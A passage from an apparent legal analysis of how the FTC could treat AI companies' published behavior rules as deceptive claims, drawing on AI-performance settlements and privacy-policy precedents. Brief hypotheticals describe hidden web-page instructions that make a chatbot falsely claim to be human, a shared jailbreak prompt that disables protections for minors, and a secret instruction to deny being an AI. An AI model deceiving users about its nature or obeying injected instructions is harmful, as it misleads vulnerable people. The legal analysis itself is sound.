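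A broken outcome promise is harder to judge because someone has to decide how much failure the words allow. Taken literally, "will not" allows none. The company would reply that anyone who has used a chatbot knows it makes mistakes, so a reasonable person reads "will not" as "almost never". But if a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one, and it is enough to mislead a significant minority of reasonable consumers.

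A court would probably still not demand perfection. The closest precedents involve guarantees. The FTC cites its 1978 *Jay Norris* decision, against a mail-order company, as a case of failure to "consistently meet" a guarantee of "immediate and prompt" delivery. One late parcel would not fit that description. For a model, the equivalent measure is the adherence rate, the share of relevant cases in which its behavior matches the published rule. Outsiders can estimate this rate only by testing the model many times. The relevant cases here are sincere questions, not role-play. No court appears to have said what adherence rate is required by a promise that a model "will not" do something.

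Silence about a failure is not automatically a misleading omission, even if the information would have been useful. In *Leonard Porter* (1976), the FTC dismissed a complaint about unmarked crafts sold in Alaska because its lawyers had not shown that buyers assumed Alaska Natives had made them by hand. A chatbot company that had never mentioned the subject could make the same defense. A company that published the rule would find this much harder because it created the expectation. If its own tests showed that the chatbot often claims to be human in long conversations, it would have to qualify the rule or take it down. In 1980, the FTC similarly charged Ford with failing to tell owners about a widespread engine defect that was expensive to repair.

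The theory of undisclosed exceptions applies when a company deliberately lets its model break the rule in some cases. The model's unpredictability is then no excuse, because it is behaving as the company intended. The FTC's July 2026 proposed statement on accuracy relies on much the same idea. According to the agency's summary (FTC, 2026), companies that distort outputs for undisclosed ideological ends may be contradicting their explicit or implicit claims to consumers. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes the draft as finding deception likely when a company steers outputs toward unexpected objectives "absent adequate disclaimers or qualifications". According to Sayyed, a footnote distinguishes such steering from hallucinations (false statements a model generates) caused by the technology's limits.

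Critics of the draft doubt that anyone can identify steering. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), by the law firm ZwillGen, argues that a model has no natural state to be steered away from, because every answer results from design choices, such as when the model should guess and when it should admit uncertainty. This is a serious problem for a general theory that AI companies owe users the "best" answer, but it matters little in the example, because the company set the baseline itself by publishing the rule. Sayyed also complains that the FTC attacks undisclosed "equity" goals while exempting undisclosed safety refusals, and would require evidence of a specific consumer expectation whatever the goal. An express rule provides much of that evidence.

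### The same rule under three sets of facts

**One failure under deliberate manipulation.** Someone spends an hour building a prompt that makes the chatbot claim to be human, and succeeds once. That person was not sincerely asking, so the chatbot did not break the rule. It is a closer case if a scammer hides instructions in a web page and the chatbot, after reading the page, tells an unsuspecting user that it is human. That answer did break the rule. But one such failure says almost nothing about how the chatbot behaves in ordinary use or whether the company trained and tested it as described, and the company made no exception. An omission claim would need proof that the company knew the trick worked reliably and that users were likely to encounter it. (Even the FTC's Eli Lilly case, which began with a single email exposing patients' addresses, turned on missing safeguards.)

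The answer changes if the company advertises resistance to manipulation. IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, claimed that nobody could fool its system with a photo or video. The FTC alleged that it lacked adequate support for this claim. If a company says nobody can trick its chatbot into posing as a human, its claim covers deliberate attempts to do so, and a successful attempt is good evidence against the claim.

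Suppose a company promises that its chatbot will not claim to be human when someone sincerely asks. Testers ask in 1,000 ordinary conversations, and the chatbot claims to be human in 80 of them, an adherence rate of 92 percent. This is a strong case of a broken outcome promise, since no one would read "will not" as allowing an 8 percent failure rate. It does not prove that the company failed to train the model, because careful training can still give poor results. But the company also said it tests each release. If it has no test results, that statement was false. If its results showed the failures, it knew about them and did not disclose them. If its tests missed a failure this common, they were probably too weak to support the rule.

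Lower failure rates are harder to judge. If a million people sincerely ask every day and the chatbot answers honestly 99.99 percent of the time, it gives 100 people a day a false answer. On the wording, the company probably has the better argument, because each person's chance of a false answer is one in ten thousand. A regulator may care more about the hundred people, especially if they have something in common. If most of them are teenagers talking to a companion character, that group's failure rate could be much higher than average, which would matter if the company aimed its claim at them.

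**A secret exemption for a business customer.** Suppose the company allows a dating service to run the model under an instruction to say that it is human. The published sentence covers anyone who sincerely asks, so it is false from the day the company grants the exemption, even if adherence in the company's own app is perfect and the dating service's users are a tiny fraction of the total. A contract or a system message would prove this without statistics. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) suggests that companies consider whether they properly document decisions about steering. That is sensible advice, but it also means investigators may find a record of the exemption.

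Blaming the model would not help the company. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson criticized language that treats AI agents like people because he sees it as a way to shield companies from liability. Ferguson said in September 2026 that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool.

The dating service could be liable separately. Atleson (2025), a former FTC attorney, explains in *Unpacking Notable Details From FTC's 'AI Washing' Cases* that an undisclosed chatbot violates the FTC Act only if the setting is commercial and the chatbot's presence is unexpected and material. A dating service whose chatbot claims to be human would easily meet those conditions, even if the AI company had never published a rule. The claim against the AI company instead depends on what its published rule led people to believe.

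### Evidence before publication

Under the approaches discussed so far, the plaintiff must prove that something was untrue. The FTC can instead ask what evidence the company had when it made the claim. This approach, called substantiation, developed from a 1972 case against Pfizer, which had advertised that a sunburn treatment would anesthetize nerves in the skin. As the law firm Davis+Gilbert recounts, the FTC decided that a company needs a reasonable basis before making such a claim. The agency dismissed the complaint but kept the principle. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law review note on the decision, stresses that an unsupported claim would break the law even if it turned out to be true.

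A company that makes an objective claim about its product also implies that it has grounds for the claim. The FTC (1984) explained in its policy statement on substantiation that consumers assume such grounds exist and would rely on the claim less if they knew the company had none. An advertiser that writes "tests prove" must have those tests. If a claim doesn't mention specific evidence, the agency decides what counts as a reasonable basis by considering the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of gathering evidence, and what experts in the field consider reasonable.

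Under these factors, a company needs fairly strong evidence for the rule against denying being an AI. The claim is specific, and a false answer could hurt someone who is lonely or the target of a fraud. A company can also test the claim for far less than a drug trial costs, by asking its model the same question thousands of times, in many languages and after long conversations. A company that published the rule without such testing would have a weak defense, and its defense would be only slightly stronger if it had tested only short questions in English or only last year's model.

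Substantiation avoids much of the difficulty that variable behavior creates. The FTC has to establish only that the company had no adequate reason to believe its own claim, not how often the chatbot lies or what rate "will not" allows. ZwillGen, which calls the proposed accuracy policy unworkable, recommends substantiation instead, which means asking what a company claims about its system and whether it has the evidence.

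Later evidence does not cure the violation, but it can reduce the consequences. The FTC may consider it when deciding whether to bring a case or how broad an order should be, and says a complaint is often inappropriate if the claim has proved true. So a company faces little practical risk if its chatbot follows the rule, even if the company tested the chatbot too late.

The doctrine covers only objective claims, so it demands much less of a company that phrases the rule as an instruction or an aim.

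### Three settlements over AI performance

In April 2025 the FTC announced a settlement with Workado, which had advertised that its software detected AI-written text with over 98 percent accuracy. The head of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection said in the press release that the product "did no better than a coin toss". According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), testing found that the underlying model correctly classified only about 53 percent of non-academic AI-generated text.

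The complaint alleged several kinds of breach. Workado had described the detector as "[t]rained on online blogs, wikipedia, essays, and more", as Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* (2025) recounts, but its model was trained on abstracts of scholarly articles, which would make the description a false statement about process. Workado had not built the model either. According to the FTC, students in Norway had developed it for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. The 98 percent figure was an outcome claim, which the agency called false or misleading, or else unsubstantiated. Because the FTC pleaded these as alternatives, its case did not depend on agreement about the true rate.

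Tests have to resemble the use that the claim covers, and a large AI company could make the same mistake that Workado allegedly made. A detector trained to recognize academic writing may do well on academic writing, but Workado's customers were checking marketing copy. Similarly, a model that discloses that it is an AI in a developer's test suite may not do so after three weeks as a user's romantic companion.

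The order, which the FTC made final in August 2025, requires Workado to have reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detection products work and to post a description of that evidence on its website within a day of making the claim. A similar order against an AI developer would put test results next to each behavior rule, which would be more useful to customers than a fine. However, Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the FTC's *Decision and Order*, and no court tested them.

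The IntelliVision case, which ended in a final order in January 2025, is a better guide to absolute wording. The company claimed its software had "zero gender or racial bias", and the FTC alleged that it lacked evidence for this. The agency did not need to decide how much bias would be tolerable, because the company had said there was none. A company that writes "will not" or "never" likewise needs evidence for an absolute claim. IntelliVision also claimed to have trained its software on millions of faces, but the FTC put the real number at images of about 100,000 people, as reported in Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*. The process claim was again easier to check, because the people in the training images could be counted.

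In September 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, a case Atleson cites as a sign of growing state interest in AI claims. Pieces sold hospitals software that summarizes patients' records, and it had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to explain what such figures mean and how it calculates them. That explanation matters as much as the number, because a company can make an error rate look tiny by counting only "severe" errors or by dividing errors by the number of sentences instead of the number of patients. An AI company could likewise make violations of the rule about denial look rare by defining "sincerely" narrowly.

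These cases show that regulators will treat statements about how an AI performs as ordinary factual claims. Atleson counts at least 13 FTC cases since 2023 alleging deceptive claims about AI or other automated tools, and notes that the agency also protects businesses as buyers, which would include developers who license a model. But the claims in these settlements appeared in sales material and were mostly numerical or absolute. The closest example to a behavior rule is NGL Labs, an anonymous messaging company that told users its AI moderation filtered out cyberbullying, a claim the FTC (2025) lists as allegedly false. That case also ended without a ruling on how much bullying the filter could miss without making the claim false.

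### "Outputs may be inaccurate"

An AI company sued over the rule would point to its terms of service. Anthropic warns in its consumer terms, which ICLE quotes, that outputs "may contain material inaccuracies even if they appear accurate". OpenAI tells users in its terms to evaluate outputs for accuracy and appropriateness. Read literally, these warnings cover the output "I am human" because it is inaccurate.

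Disclaimers about accuracy would probably not protect the company in most versions of the example. A warning that a chatbot gets facts wrong prepares people for a wrong date or a made-up citation, but it gives them no reason to doubt a separate, specific promise about what the chatbot will say when they ask whether it is an AI. Advice to check the answer doesn't help much either, because for many people the obvious way to check is to ask the chatbot.

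The case law on fine print mostly favors the plaintiff. The makers of Listerine stated that the mouthwash would not absolutely prevent colds, then promised fewer colds, and the FTC held that these formal caveats did not correct the false message. In *Giant Food* (1962), it agreed that a disclaimer was inadequate because few if any readers would read it. Yet in the *Litton* case, the agency accepted fine print as a reasonable place for a qualification "of only limited relevance". So the more a disclaimer takes away from the main claim, the more prominent it has to be. The proposed AI statement likewise requires disclaimers to be "persistent and prominent", as quoted by Sayyed.

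The strongest recent authority for AI companies is *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a man sued over allegedly defamatory output from ChatGPT. Atleson reports that a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company had disclosed the tool's limitations. But it was a defamation case, and the disclosures covered the same problem that led to the suit, inaccurate output. Even ICLE accepts that the FTC may investigate whether providers honor "their concrete representations".

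A general warning therefore helps the company most against the weakest claims. It supports reading "will not" as "almost never", which would defeat a claim based on one manipulated answer. It does little to excuse an 8 percent failure rate, and nothing to excuse the secret exemption, because the exemption is a deliberate instruction, not an inaccuracy. A caveat beside the rule would protect the company much better. If the company wrote that its chatbot had claimed to be human in 8 percent of long test conversations, few people could say that the rule had misled them. OpenAI's statement that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec is somewhere in between. It appears in the same document as the rules, but it doesn't specify which rules the models break or how often.

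### Whether users care about the rule

To be deceptive, a false claim must also be material to consumers. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and the rule about denying being an AI is an express claim. The presumption also covers claims that significantly involve health or safety, and may cover claims about a product's central characteristics. It applies to an omission if the seller knew or should have known that ordinary consumers would need the missing information. This would cover the company that tested its chatbot, saw the failures, and said nothing.

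But a company can rebut the presumption with evidence, and AI companies have a better argument here than most advertisers. The agency justifies the presumption by quoting the Supreme Court's assumption in *Central Hudson* that a business promotes what it believes consumers are interested in. That assumption makes less sense for a long technical document published partly for researchers and policymakers than for an advertisement. The company could produce traffic figures showing that almost no customers open the page. A plaintiff would look for places where the company used the rule to sell, such as a launch announcement or a presentation to business customers.

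The presumption of materiality is weaker for implied claims. Sayyed points out that the 1983 statement calls for "special caution" where the presumption does not apply, and criticizes the FTC for presuming that an implied promise of accuracy is material across a whole industry. The same problem would arise with model specifications, because many of their sentences are instructions that become factual claims only by implication.

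Where no presumption applies, the FTC looks for a reliable survey, credible testimony, or evidence that the feature commands a higher price. There is little direct evidence of this kind about AI behavior rules. The agency's draft cites a figure that consumers accept more than 90 percent of AI outputs without checking them. Sayyed objects that this may show that people rely on chatbots, but not what they expect about training. It is even weaker evidence that they compared constitutions before subscribing.

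ICLE's argument that the FTC should hold back provides some indirect evidence of materiality. ICLE argues that competition already disciplines AI companies, and cites Google's quick revision of its chatbot after public criticism of ideologically charged false outputs. It adds that companies increasingly market their products as more accurate or neutral than rivals', and that dissatisfied users can switch. If users do switch because of how a chatbot behaves, its behavior is material, and so is a false statement about it. The argument is therefore better evidence for materiality than against enforcement, although it concerns how chatbots behave and not whether anyone reads the rules.

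The FTC also says it will look closely before suing over products that are inexpensive, frequently purchased, and easy to evaluate, because sellers who want repeat business have little reason to lie. Sayyed thinks many AI services fit this description but concedes that some outputs are harder to evaluate. The rule against a model denying that it is an AI is a clear exception, because a user who asks whether they are talking to a person and is falsely told yes may never find out.

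A claim can be material because it affects how people use a product, even if it doesn't affect whether they buy it. The FTC brought a complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for installing an oil filter in cars people already owned. People may confide in, believe, or send money to someone they think is human when they would not do so with a machine. So the rule against denying being an AI would probably be material even if nobody chose a chatbot because of it, at least for people who knew of the rule and trusted the answer they got. It is less clear that a rule about how an agent should treat side effects in a simulated task would be material. To establish that, the FTC might need to commission a survey that shows some users the rule as published and others the rule with its real failure rate, then compares which product they choose.

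## What privacy-policy enforcement established

Privacy policies are the closest precedent for AI behavior documents. When American websites began publishing them in the 1990s, no general privacy statute governed what companies could do with customers' data, and few customers read the policies. The FTC enforced them anyway, by treating false statements about data as a deceptive practice under Section 5. Nearly all the companies it accused settled, so the record consists mostly of FTC allegations and settlement terms, with few court rulings.

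### GeoCities, Eli Lilly and Gateway Learning

GeoCities, which hosted personal home pages, had more than 1.8 million members in 1998. Its sign-up form asked for required details, such as name and date of birth, and optional ones, such as income and marital status. GeoCities promised on the form not to share the optional details without permission. It also said, on a web page about its email program and in a newsletter, that it would "NEVER" give members' information to anyone without permission. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of GeoCities* (1998), alleged that the company sold or rented this information to outsiders, some of whom sent members advertising they had not requested.

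The FTC also challenged a claim that GeoCities had never stated. It alleged that by promoting a children's club and contests, the site implied that GeoCities itself collected and kept the children's details. In fact, third parties ran both and held the information.

The FTC described the GeoCities case as its first involving internet privacy. In the final order, the FTC (1999) barred GeoCities from misrepresenting why it collected or used personal information. GeoCities also had to post a prominent privacy notice, get parents' consent before collecting information from children, and offer to delete what it already held. The FTC had therefore enforced privacy promises made on a form and in a newsletter, and GeoCities had to post a full notice only because it settled.

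The drug company Eli Lilly carelessly disclosed the email addresses of 669 subscribers to a service that reminded people to take Prozac, its antidepressant. On June 27, 2001, an employee used a newly written program to tell subscribers that the service was ending, and the program put every address in the "To" line, where all of them could see it. The FTC acknowledged in its complaint, *In the Matter of Eli Lilly and Company* (2002), that Lilly had not meant to disclose the addresses.

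Lilly had said that it respected visitors' privacy and had security measures in place to protect their information, but it had never promised that no address would leak. The FTC interpreted Lilly's statements as an implied promise to take "steps appropriate under the circumstances", and alleged that Lilly had not taken them. According to the FTC, Lilly had not properly trained its staff in privacy, had not supervised an employee who had no experience with such programs, and had not tested the program internally before using it. The FTC also alleged that Lilly had not done everything that some of its own written policies required.

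Lilly agreed to set up an information security program and separately paid $160,000 to a group of states, according to E-TIPS's *Eli Lilly Fined for Accidental Disclosure of Personal Information* (2002). The ACLU, which had alerted the FTC after hearing from a patient, complained that the federal settlement included neither a fine nor compensation for the people whose information was disclosed.

Gateway Learning sold the Hooked on Phonics reading products. It told parents, "We do not sell, rent or loan" personal information without explicit consent, and promised to notify them of material changes to its practices. The FTC's *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp* (2004) alleges that in April 2003 the company began renting out customers' names, addresses, phone numbers and purchase histories, along with their children's age ranges and genders. It did not change the policy to allow this until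 June 20, and then did nothing to draw attention to the change. By the time it suspended the rentals in July, it had earned about $4,608 from them.

The FTC brought three charges against Gateway. It alleged that the rentals were deceptive because they contradicted the original promise, and that the policy change was deceptive because Gateway had promised to notify customers of such changes but only replaced the text. It also alleged that applying the new policy to old data was an *unfair* practice, because it was likely to cause substantial injury that customers could not reasonably avoid, having already handed over their information under different terms.

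According to the FTC, this was its first case about a material change to a privacy policy. The order required Gateway to get customers' opt-in consent before applying any future material change to information it already held. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2004) states that the order would last 20 years and that Gateway had to give up the $4,608. The agency was willing to bring a case over a broken promise even though the profit was small and so was the alleged harm, which consisted of unwanted mail and telemarketing calls.

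### Google's help page and TRUSTe's annual checks

In 2012, Google agreed to pay $22.5 million to settle a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) case over a statement on a help page. Google let people opt out of an advertising cookie, a small file that tracks which websites they visit, by installing a plug-in. It had no plug-in for Safari, Apple's browser, but told Safari users that keeping the browser's default settings, which blocked such cookies, "effectively accomplishes the same thing". The FTC alleged that Google exploited an exception in those settings to place the cookies anyway.

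Manatt's *Google to Pay $22.5 Million Fine to FTC Over Privacy Violations* reports that a graduate student exposed the practice and that Google called it unintentional. Consumer Watchdog (2012), an advocacy group, told the FTC that Google removed the references to Safari from the help page after someone confronted the company about the research.

In its complaint, the FTC also alleged that Google had misrepresented its compliance with the Network Advertising Initiative's code of conduct. Google had said that it belonged to the initiative, whose members must follow the code. According to JD Supra, the code required members to post a clear notice describing how they collected data. Google had posted no such notice about the Safari cookies.

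The FTC could not have fined Google for a first violation of Section 5. It could fine Google here because the company had settled an earlier case in October 2011, over a social network called Buzz, and had agreed not to misrepresent users' control over their information or its own compliance with privacy programs. Bloomberg Law's *The FTC v. Google Saga* (2012) points out that the new complaint alleged violations of the settlement order, not of Section 5 itself. A company that had never settled with the FTC could have published the same help page without risking that fine.

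TRUSTe awarded privacy seals to websites that met its standards, and said on its own website that it recertified every holder each year. The FTC alleged in 2014 that TRUSTe had skipped this annual check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe had promised to follow a process, and the charge did not depend on whether any of the websites had mishandled data.

TRUSTe had also given its clients standard wording that described it as a nonprofit. After it became a for-profit company in 2008, it did not make them update the wording, so their privacy policies still called it a nonprofit. TRUSTe paid $200,000. The order, which the FTC (2015) made final the following March, prohibits it from misrepresenting its certification process and from giving other companies the means to mislead people about it.

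### Snapchat's disappearing messages

Snapchat's case is the most useful one for AI because the company promised that its product would behave in a way that other people could circumvent. Users sent each other photos and videos that were supposed to vanish within seconds. Snapchat said a message "disappears forever" after the timer runs out, and its FAQ said there was no way to view an image after that. It also promised to tell senders if the recipient took a screenshot.

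The FTC's *In the Matter of Snapchat, Inc.* described several ways around these features. Until October 2013, recipients could connect a phone to a computer and copy the video files. They could also open their messages in apps by other developers, which ignored the timer. People had downloaded ten of these apps as many as 1.7 million times from Google's store alone. On older iPhones, recipients could take a screenshot without alerting the sender by quickly pressing the Home button twice. A security researcher warned Snapchat in June 2012 that it would be "pretty easy" to write a tool for saving images, but the company kept making the claim.

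The FTC alleged only that a message "may not disappear forever", which was enough to contradict a promise that it would. It did not say what share of messages survived. That share may well have been small, since users were sending more than 350 million messages a day by September 2013.

The Snapchat complaint seems to impose strict liability for other people's workarounds, but the FTC's chair, Edith Ramirez, denied this. *Snapchat Settles Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Charges* (The National Law Review, 2014) reports that, in reply to an audience question, she said the agency was not holding Snapchat responsible for what unrelated third parties did. She said a developer has to correct its claims once it is on notice that others have widely marketed tools that undermine them. Her explanation is sensible, but it was an informal remark and is narrower than the complaint, which includes workarounds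 that needed no marketed tool. LexBlog objected that the FTC had conflated the widely publicized workarounds with a separate problem, the researcher's warning about a weakness in the app's design.

Other charges against Snapchat were simpler. The company said in its privacy policy that it did not track location, but its Android app sent location data to an analytics contractor for about four months. It also promised "reasonable" security measures but did not check that new users owned the phone numbers they entered. As a result, some people sent private photos to strangers. Snapchat accepted an order requiring 20 years of monitoring by an independent privacy professional, according to the FTC. The agency could seek civil penalties only if Snapchat later violated that order.

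### Facebook's two settlements

The FTC's eight-count 2012 complaint against Facebook alleged that the company had misled users about their privacy settings, about how much information it shared with advertisers and outside app developers, and about what it did to verify those developers' security. It also alleged that Facebook had misstated its compliance with international privacy protocols. Facebook settled and agreed, under an order that runs until 2032, not to misrepresent how it protects users' information and to maintain a comprehensive privacy program.

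According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's timeline, *Facebook’s 2011 FTC Consent Order*, the FTC did not charge Facebook with any violations between 2012 and 2018, despite numerous complaints. The agency confirmed an investigation in March 2018, after news that data on 87 million users had reached the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica. The government later alleged that Facebook had begun violating the order almost immediately, though the order may have restrained the company in ways that outsiders could not see.

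The government's 2019 complaint alleged that Facebook users who limited their posts to "Friends" were still exposing them to the developers of apps those friends used. AP's *The Latest* reports that when the 2012 order took effect, Facebook had a disclaimer about this sharing at the top of its privacy settings page, and that the disclaimer was gone four months later. Facebook also collected phone numbers to make accounts more secure and then used them for advertising. It allegedly considered how much money developers brought in when it enforced its rules against them.

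Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion. The government put this at $5.56 per violation, which implies about 900 million violations. Facebook also agreed to regular outside assessments of its privacy practices, a new privacy committee on its board, and regular certifications of compliance by its chief executive. The US District Court (2020) in Washington approved the settlement. The judge called the alleged conduct "stunning" but wrote that, in reviewing a settlement, the court could not assume that Facebook had broken the law or the 2012 order.

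### Settlements as precedent

Solove and Hartzog (2013), in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, made the best-known argument that these settlements amount to law. They accept that more than fifteen years of enforcement had produced "no meaningful body of judicial decisions". But they argue that the FTC's cases are the functional equivalent of common law, which courts build up decision by decision, because companies study the settlements when deciding how to handle data. In a summary of the article, Solove also rejects the view that the FTC merely enforces promises, and says its cases contain the foundations for rules that do not depend on what a company has said. Tushnet (2016), in *Chris Jay Hoofnagle, Federal Trade Commission Privacy Law and Policy (2016)*, reports that Hoofnagle considers the agency's work, mostly through settlements, the most important regulation of information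 privacy in the country.

The FTC's privacy orders seem to build on each other, as Solove and Hartzog describe. The FTC first required opt-in consent for changed practices in its Gateway order, and it included a similar term in its 2011 Google order. Google also promised not to misstate its compliance with outside privacy programs, and Facebook made a very similar promise in its own order. A lawyer advising a website in 2013 should have taken this pattern into account.

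A judge might not follow the FTC's settlements as precedent. *FTC Process and the Misguided Notion of an FTC "Common Law"* argues that more than 50 data-security complaints and settlements do not amount to common law in the traditional sense. It says the FTC's process differs so much from ordinary litigation that it probably also produces different rules. In a common-law case, a judge hears both sides and gives reasons for the decision, whereas in a settlement the agency's theory goes unanswered, and the company may have signed only because litigation would have cost more. The Mercatus Center's *Informational Injury in FTC Privacy and Data Security Cases* urges the FTC to follow the common-law model more closely.

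Court approval of a settlement does little to answer this objection. Consumer Watchdog opposed Google's settlement because it thought the penalty was too small and wanted Google to admit liability. Judge Susan Illston asked only whether the deal was "fair, adequate and reasonable", and deferred to the FTC's judgment (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Approving Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Civil Penalty Judgment*, 2012). Google consistently denied violating the Buzz order. J. Thomas Rosch, one of the five FTC commissioners, voted against the settlement and questioned whether accepting such a denial could be in the public interest.

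The objection is stronger against some of these cases than others. Gateway said it did not rent out data and then rented it out, and a court would almost certainly have called that a false statement. The FTC's theories against Lilly and Snapchat required more interpretation. A judge might have refused to find a promise of "appropriate" care in a few sentences about respecting privacy, or held that ordinary users understood "disappears forever" to mean "unless someone goes out of their way to save it". An AI case would probably depend on this kind of interpretation, so the settlements are much better evidence of what the FTC would charge than of what it could win.

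### When passengers sued over privacy policies

Customers who went to court themselves did badly. Northwest Airlines gave NASA three months of passenger data for research into passenger profiling. It had told customers that it did not sell their data to third parties and that they were "in complete control" of their travel planning, including the use of their information.

Out-Law News' *Data sharing lawsuit dismissed because privacy policy unread* reported that a federal court in Minnesota dismissed passengers' lawsuits against Northwest, partly because they could not show that they had read the policy. A court in North Dakota reached the same result. Internet Library, a site that summarizes court decisions, lists three problems with the contract claim there: the policy was a broad statement that did not create a contract, the plaintiffs did not say they had read it, and they did not identify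 any damages. The Minnesota judge also wrote that Northwest's motives for helping a government agency after a terrorist attack "cannot be questioned", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2004).

JetBlue made a clearer promise not to disclose personal information to third parties, then disclosed it. In *When Does a Privacy Policy Breach Support a Breach of Contract Claim*, Goldman thought the resulting contract claim looked much stronger than the plaintiffs' others. Although none of the plaintiffs said they had read the policy, the court assumed it was a valid contract. The claim still failed. In a later case over Delta's data security, the court held that the airline's policy was not a contract. Manatt's *Court Holds Delta’s Privacy Policy Isn’t a Contract* notes that the judge cited language in the policy about not creating legal rights or obligations.

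The FTC faces few of these obstacles, but Northwest also won before a regulator. EPIC had asked the Department of Transportation, which enforces its own ban on unfair and deceptive practices by airlines, to act against Northwest. The department refused in its *Order Dismissing Complaint* (2004). Its main reason, quoted in EFF (2004), was that the policy "did not unambiguously preclude" sharing data with the federal government.

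The department resolved every ambiguity in the company's favor, whereas the FTC considers the overall impression a reasonable reader would get. The decision does not bind the FTC, and it seems wrong, since someone told that they control the use of their information is unlikely to expect NASA to have it. Still, it shows that an official can read a loosely written policy narrowly enough to make it unenforceable, and much of what AI companies publish is looser than Northwest's policy.

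### What carries over to AI documents

The FTC's complaints against GeoCities, Lilly, Gateway and Snapchat do not name a single customer who had read the statement at issue, which helps anyone who wants to enforce a model specification. However, most of these statements appeared close to where people signed up or handed over data. GeoCities put its promise on the form itself, Lilly linked to its policy just above the "Submit" button, and Snapchat put its claim on the page where people downloaded the app. A user can open a ChatGPT account without seeing the Model Spec, which strengthens OpenAI's defense on materiality.

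Google's help page is a closer match. Few Safari users would have looked for it, but those who did were worried about tracking and wanted to know whether they had to do anything about it. Someone who looks up how Claude treats users at risk of self-harm is in much the same position, and a wrong answer misleads the people who care most about it.

The privacy precedents also apply to codes of conduct that a company has said it follows. Google's case alone is weak authority for this, because the 2011 order expressly covered such claims. But the FTC's 2012 complaint against Facebook included a count about international privacy protocols that rested directly on Section 5. An AI company that says it complies with its own safety framework, or with the 2023 White House pledges, has made a similar claim. The advertising code in Google's case required a notice, and anyone could check whether Google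 had posted one. The pledges that use verbs like "prioritizing" can't be checked this way.

Lilly's case matters most for accidents. Suppose an engineer at an AI company changes a chatbot's system message without testing the change, and the chatbot starts encouraging users to stop taking their medication. Even though the company did not intend this, the FTC could make the same argument it made against Lilly if the company's published documents had described careful testing. The violation would be the failure to test the change, which the FTC would discover by investigating the chatbot's bad answers.

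TRUSTe's case is a warning to the outside firms that evaluate AI models. A firm that says it tests every release has made a promise about its own process, which it can break even if the model behaves perfectly. If the firm also gives the AI company wording to publish, such as a description of the firm as independent, the FTC may hold the firm responsible for that wording, and the AI company would remain responsible for repeating it.

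The rule against retroactive changes applies only partly to AI behavior commitments. Gateway's customers could not take back information they had already given, but most people who dislike a new version of a model specification can stop using the model. An unfairness charge would be stronger if customers were locked in, for example because they had paid for a year or built a product around the old rules. It would be strongest if the company had promised that its chatbot would keep users' confidences and then applied a looser rule to confidences users had already shared.

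Gateway's timing is more relevant. For more than two months its published policy was false because it had already adopted a new practice. OpenAI tries to do the opposite by writing the Spec slightly ahead of its models. But if it began training a model toward a rule that contradicted the published one, it would be in Gateway's position until it updated the document. Marked-up comparisons, like those Anthropic publishes for its Responsible Scaling Policy, would help a company answer a charge that it had hidden a change, but not a charge that it had made the change before updating its policy.

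### Where a model differs from a database

When a company rents out a mailing list, its employees decide to do it, sign a contract, send the file and record the income. Such records allowed the FTC to calculate Gateway's earnings to within a few dollars. The government's case against Facebook drew on "millions of pages" of investigative material, according to the World Privacy Forum's *Highlights of the FTC and DOJ Facebook complaint and order*. With records like these, an investigator can often prove that a company broke its promise without estimating how many times it did so.

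Usually nobody at an AI company decides that its model will give a particular bad answer, and the answer depends partly on what the user typed. The company's files may contain test results and complaints, but rarely a decision to break its published commitments. Privacy enforcement is therefore a good analogy for a claim that a company skipped its tests or trained toward a hidden goal, but a much weaker one for a claim that its chatbot sometimes gives bad answers.

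The Snapchat case is the main reason not to dismiss the second kind of claim. The FTC treated an absolute promise about a product's behavior as false because the behavior could fail, without giving a failure rate. A plaintiff could argue that "will not deny being an AI" is false for the same reason. But the workarounds in that case were reliable. Anyone with an older iPhone could press the button twice and get the same result, and Snapchat eventually closed the gap in its video storage by encrypting the files. A chatbot may fail once in a thousand conversations for reasons nobody can identify, and retraining may not fully fix the problem. So the case better supports a claim about a known method that regularly makes a model break its rules than one about scattered, unexplained failures.

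The user's role also differs, although the difference does not always favor the company. In Snapchat's case, the recipient defeated the timer and the sender was misled. People who jailbreak a chatbot, using a prompt designed to make it break its rules, usually get the answer themselves, and nobody has misled them. But suppose a parent lets a teenager use a chatbot because of the company's published protections for minors, and the teenager finds a widely shared prompt that turns those protections off. The parent is then in the same position as the Snapchat sender. If Ramirez's explanation is right, the company would have to correct its claim once it knew that such prompts were widely shared.

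Her explanation could also be too broad. AI companies know that people will keep finding jailbreaks, so a broad duty to respond to notice would put any firm statement about behavior at permanent legal risk. Companies probably have to correct the statement rather than perfect the model. Snapchat could have complied at any time by telling users that recipients might be able to save their messages. An AI company could likewise add a caveat beside the rule, though it may prefer to make the rule vaguer.

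Finally, the FTC could judge Lilly's and Snapchat's precautions against fairly ordinary practices. It faulted Lilly for not testing a program before using it, and said Snapchat could have verified phone numbers with "common and readily available methods". Developers agree less about how much training or testing is enough to make a language model follow a rule. So the FTC would find it easier to prove that an AI company skipped a step it advertised than that it did the step badly.

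## What the FTC can do, and what it has begun

Only the FTC can enforce Section 5. Customers who think a company broke its published rules can complain to the agency, but they cannot make it act, and courts do not let them sue under Section 5 themselves. To sue, they have to rely on state law. Under federal law, enforcement of a behavior commitment therefore depends on the FTC's powers and its willingness to use them.

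### From a demand for documents to a penalty

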